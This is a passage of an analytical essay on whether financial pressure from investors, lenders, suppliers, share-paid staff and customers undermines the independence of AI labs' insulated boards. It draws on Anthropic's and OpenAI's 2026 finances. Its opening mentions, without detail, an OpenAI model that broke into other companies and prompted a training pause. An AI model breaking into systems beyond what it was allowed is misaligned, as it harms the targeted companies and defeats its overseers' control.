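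OpenAI had further reasons to stop. A model that has just broken into other companies is a legal liability, so pausing it would make sense even for a company that cared only about its finances. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. The company was also short of computing power, so a pause in training may have set it back less than at another time. By mid-September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). OpenAI has since said the pause hurt it competitively, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

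Evidence from so few labs is weak. Suppose insulation made no difference, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were equally likely to be the first to announce a pause. The chance that one of the two labs with outside controllers went first would still be two in three. If only labs with outside controllers ever paused, that chance would be 100%. Someone who thought these two theories equally likely before August 2026 should have raised their confidence in the second from 50% to only 60% after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's decision not to pause, in the same week, should have lowered it part of the way back to 50%.

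An open disagreement would be far more informative, for example if the OpenAI Foundation's committee halted a model that Altman had approved, or if the directors elected by Anthropic's trustees blocked a release that its founders wanted. The only public fight between an insulated board and a lab's management was at OpenAI in November 2023, and the board lost.

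## Money, suppliers and staff as sources of pressure

OpenAI's board lost that fight to staff and a business partner who had no vote on it. The sixth premise is that such pressure does not replace shareholders' power once insulation removes it. The pressure on a lab depends largely on how much outside money it needs.

### The cost of staying at the frontier

Suppose a lab expects to have $10 billion left next year after paying for everything except research, and its next model will cost $25 billion. It could cover the other $15 billion by selling non-voting shares, borrowing, or persuading a cloud company to accept later payment, and none of those backers would get to choose a director. But any of them can refuse, and without the $15 billion the lab trains a smaller model or none. So even controllers whom nobody can dismiss have to consider what would persuade backers to fund the lab.

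OpenAI had trouble raising enough money as a charity. Its backers, including Musk, announced pledges of $1 billion when it started in 2015, but the nonprofit raised only about $130 million in donations. In 2017 it spent about $8 million on cloud computing, while DeepMind, whose losses Google covered, spent more than $400 million in total. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing and hiring. A charity cannot sell shares to investors or give them to staff as a start-up does.

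The nonprofit would receive anything the first investors earned beyond 100 times their money. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests conflicted with the nonprofit's. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later.

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns determined who would get the money if the company became extremely profitable. It did little to reduce investors' influence, because hardly any investment returns 100 times its cost, so the limit would seldom have affected a decision to invest. When OpenAI later wanted much larger sums, investors objected even to this limit, and it was removed in the 2025 restructuring. They had no vote on the matter, but they could press for the change by refusing to invest.

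The sums are now far bigger. Anthropic's public offering raised $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026), and seven companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing over eight years. Press reports in February 2026 said OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but the change suggests some of these plans are less firm than they sound.

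### Investors who can decline

An investor can put pressure on a lab without removing anyone, by staying out of a funding round. The lab then has to accept less money, a lower price or new terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had cut the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion. At a lower valuation, a lab must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

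Whether this pushes a lab towards speed depends on the investors' mood. Worried investors, like those who sold AI shares in the autumn of 2026, may push a lab to spend more slowly but sell sooner.

Cash and profits weaken the pressure, and Anthropic has had both. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and that it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz, who counts slightly differently, estimated that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion. Zinner reports that it expected about $117 billion from November's share sales after costs. Added to the $122 billion, that makes roughly $240 billion, enough to let Anthropic disappoint investors for quite a while, which a lab that needs a new funding round every year cannot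 do.

### Bills that don't stop when the lab does

Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its cash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its figures from the November 10 version of the prospectus. The table divides the total by period and gives a simple yearly average for each, but the actual bills will be less even.

| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
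|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| After 2030, nearly all by 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. It therefore has to grow a good deal just to pay for computers it has already ordered. It told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (quoted by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

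Fixed contracts also make a pause more expensive. Suppose a lab rents chips for $1 billion a month and uses 80% of them to develop new models, about the same share as in Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026. If it stops that work for three months and pays only for the chips it uses, it saves $2.4 billion, which partly makes up for the delay. If it has to pay for all the chips regardless, it saves nothing, and its finance chief has to justify spending $2.4 billion on idle chips.

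During a pause, a lab can switch its chips to serving customers if customers want them. A lab that is short of capacity, as OpenAI was in August, may even earn more for a few months by doing this. Fixed contracts put the most pressure on a lab that has rented more capacity than it can sell.

Anthropic has some flexibility in its spending commitments, but little in the first year. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total in the previous version of the filing came from agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions. Only $4.3 billion of that was due in the first year, out of $69.8 billion due that year in total. The conditions include whether suppliers can obtain financing, sites and regulatory approval, so Anthropic could withdraw if a data centre were never built. They would not obviously help a lab that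 wanted to slow down because its model was dangerous.

Other deals are easier to leave. According to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, either side can end Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $45 billion, with 90 days' notice. At $1.25 billion a month, leaving would cost less than $4 billion. But shorter commitments cost more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes how extra short-term capacity helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss in the third. A lab that wanted to be free to pause would have to give up some profit every year.

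If Anthropic delayed its next model by six months and lost a third of its revenue in the meantime, it would lose about $11 billion at the third quarter's rate, or less than 5% of its cash. Money would therefore not prevent a pause of that length. Several years without growth would be much harder to afford, because the company's payments to suppliers rise well above its present revenue from late 2027. Suppliers might then agree to wait, since they would not benefit from its bankruptcy, but Anthropic would be in a weak negotiating position.

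### Lenders and the Bank of England's warning

Unlike a shareholder, a lender gains nothing extra when a risky bet succeeds, and it may lose the loan if the bet fails, so lenders usually discourage financial risk. Someone who lends a lab $10 billion at 8% is due $10.8 billion after a year whether the lab wins the race or comes fourth. But lenders also want the lab to have steady income. Loan contracts often require a borrower to keep its cash or earnings above a set level and let the lender demand early repayment if it doesn't. A lab close to that level has a strong reason to release whatever it can sell. A lab can most easily avoid this pressure by borrowing little.

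Large cloud companies, which build data centres and rent them to labs, have done most of the borrowing for AI so far. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that these companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Including chip makers and data-centre operators, the industry is borrowing more than the British government. The Bank also put the cloud companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026)).

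The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026). It warned that deepening links between companies and markets made trouble in one place more likely to spread. Financing is circular when a company invests in its own customer. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, and Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion for computing services over the coming years.

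A cloud company that owes money to bondholders can't easily excuse a lab from its fixed payments, so the lab will probably still have to make them. But the same debt could slow the whole field. If bond buyers lost confidence, suppliers would build less, and Anthropic warned investors that it might then receive its capacity late or not at all. The shortage would slow rival labs too, so they could do much less to fill the gap than if one careful lab paused. The slowdown would be unrelated to danger, so it might come when models were harmless and end just as they became risky. A lab struggling to survive in the meantime could cut its safety testing along with everything else.

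A crash could also weaken the discipline that lenders impose on a lab. If governments feared that a failing lab would bring down its suppliers and their creditors, they might rescue it. Managers who expected a rescue would face a soft budget constraint.

### Suppliers who own shares

Several of Anthropic's suppliers have bought its shares, often as part of a deal to sell it more computing. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investment research page, Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if certain milestones were met (*Anthropic IPO Preview*).

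A supplier that owns shares in a lab has different interests from an ordinary shareholder. Suppose a supplier owns 13% of a lab, about Google's stake in Anthropic, and makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of computing it sells. If the lab cancelled a $10 billion training run, the supplier would save $1.3 billion through its shares but lose $3 billion in profit on the computing. It would therefore prefer the run to go ahead, even if the run wasted the lab's money.

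Milestones can turn that preference into an incentive for the lab. Zinner describes an agreement under which AMD, a chip maker, would buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, so installing them more slowly would delay the money. In November AMD bought half of those shares early, and Google turned $10 billion of its promised financing into a purchase. Anthropic no longer has to meet any condition to get that $12.5 billion, so the two deals reduced the suppliers' leverage as well as adding to its cash.

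Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers loans to help it pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's rival xAI, also supplies Anthropic with computing capacity and could withdraw it in 90 days.

Nobody has shown that a supplier has used any of this to hurry Anthropic, and a supplier that tried might lose a very large customer. Anthropic also runs its models on three families of chips, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which makes it harder for one supplier to dictate terms. The threat would be more serious for a smaller lab with a single cloud provider.

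### Staff paid in shares

Lab staff who are paid partly in shares have the same interest in growth as outside shareholders. An engineer with $4 million of shares loses $200,000 on paper if a delay takes 5% off the lab's value. She can't vote out the directors, but she knows how the models work and can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023.

Shares also tie staff to the lab. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence in the company's handling of AI risk, refused to sign, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. Staff who fear losing their shares are less likely to warn the public, or a board that depends on them for information.

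Staff can push towards caution as well. Anthropic's founders were OpenAI employees who left over disagreements about its direction. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, said that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic. Researchers like these are scarce, so a lab that wants to keep them has a reason to spend on safety. But if most of a lab's worried staff leave, those who remain are less likely to object.

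The listing may weaken the link between staff pay and speed at Anthropic. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when it arranges a sale, often around a funding round, so they need the round to succeed. Employees of a listed company can sell once any initial restriction ends. Those who have sold enough to buy a house and build up savings have less to lose financially by supporting a delay, or by resigning if the company won't delay. On the other hand, staff who keep their shares can now see how each decision affects the price the same day.

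### Customers who switch

Anthropic's customers can leave almost as easily as its staff. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and that many contracts let them cut back or stop with little or no notice.

Some customers appear to have moved to rivals in 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to customers' dislike of some Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though he also mentions problems with how Anthropic retained customers' data and claims that demand dips in summer. Growth of 47% in three months is still extremely fast, but Anthropic has signed contracts that assume rapid growth, so a few disappointing releases would worry it more than they would a company with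 smaller commitments.

Customers therefore push towards speed more directly than shareholders do. They only need to notice that another model is better today, whereas shareholders have to form a view of the lab's future. Customers do care about some kinds of safety, since no company wants a model that leaks its secrets or deletes its files. They have much less reason to care about external risks, such as the model helping a stranger build a weapon.

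Long contracts weaken the pressure. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. By June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of such revenue still to come, less than a sixth of the payments it owes in the year from October. Having many customers also helps because none can threaten the company alone, though they could all leave in the same month for the same reason. Tully reports that 11,900 businesses were each bringing in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

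### Selling the shares or voting them

An investor who thinks a lab is being reckless can sell the shares (exit) or keep them and vote for a change (voice). Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compared the two in a mathematical model of companies that harm outsiders. In the model, voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about other people, while selling does so only if everybody cares a great deal.

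A small shareholder loses little money by voting for a delay that lowers profits. Suppose a delay would cost a lab $1 billion and spare outsiders $3 billion of harm, and she owns a millionth of the shares. If her vote is decisive, she loses $1,000 and everyone else together gains about $2 billion. Even if she values a stranger's dollar at only a millionth of her own, that gain is worth about $2,000 to her, which is more than she loses, so she votes for the delay.

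If she sells instead, someone else owns her millionth of the company and the release goes ahead. Her sale matters only if enough others sell to push the share price down. To keep it down, the sellers must keep refusing to buy the shares back at the lower price, which takes much stronger principles than voting. Customers who boycott a product have the same difficulty. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, notes that 38% of Americans were boycotting at least one company.

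The result reverses when most investors are purely selfish. They would always outvote the others, so selling does more good than voting, though it still generally falls short of the best outcome.

The founders of Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet can outvote outside shareholders, so cautious shareholders can only sell their shares. Voting would work better than selling if most shareholders care at least a little about harm to the public, so in that case insulation has removed a useful check, but otherwise the public has lost nothing. The model also assumes that shareholders understand the harm and vote on the decision itself. In practice, fund managers cast many of the votes and few AI investors seem to ask about catastrophes, so the loss is smaller than the theory suggests.

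The same reasoning applies to the people who do hold the votes. A delay that took 1% off Anthropic's value would cost a founder with $20 billion of shares $200 million, or $40 million if the founder keeps the pledge to give away 80%. A small shareholder with $10,000 would lose $100. Founders therefore need much stronger convictions than small shareholders to vote for the same delay, though some may have them. The trustees would lose nothing, so they are closer to the voters in the model than anyone else at any lab.

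Anthropic's suppliers Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company, and selling their shares could give other investors many more votes. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. As long as the founders stayed united, they could still outvote all the buyers.

Investors who sell or refuse to buy a lab's shares put more pressure on it when it is issuing new ones. Refusing to buy new shares leaves the lab with less cash, while trades between investors affect it only through the share price. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a share sale in October 2026, according to Radar Digital, so Zuckerberg still needs willing buyers even though he holds a majority of the votes.
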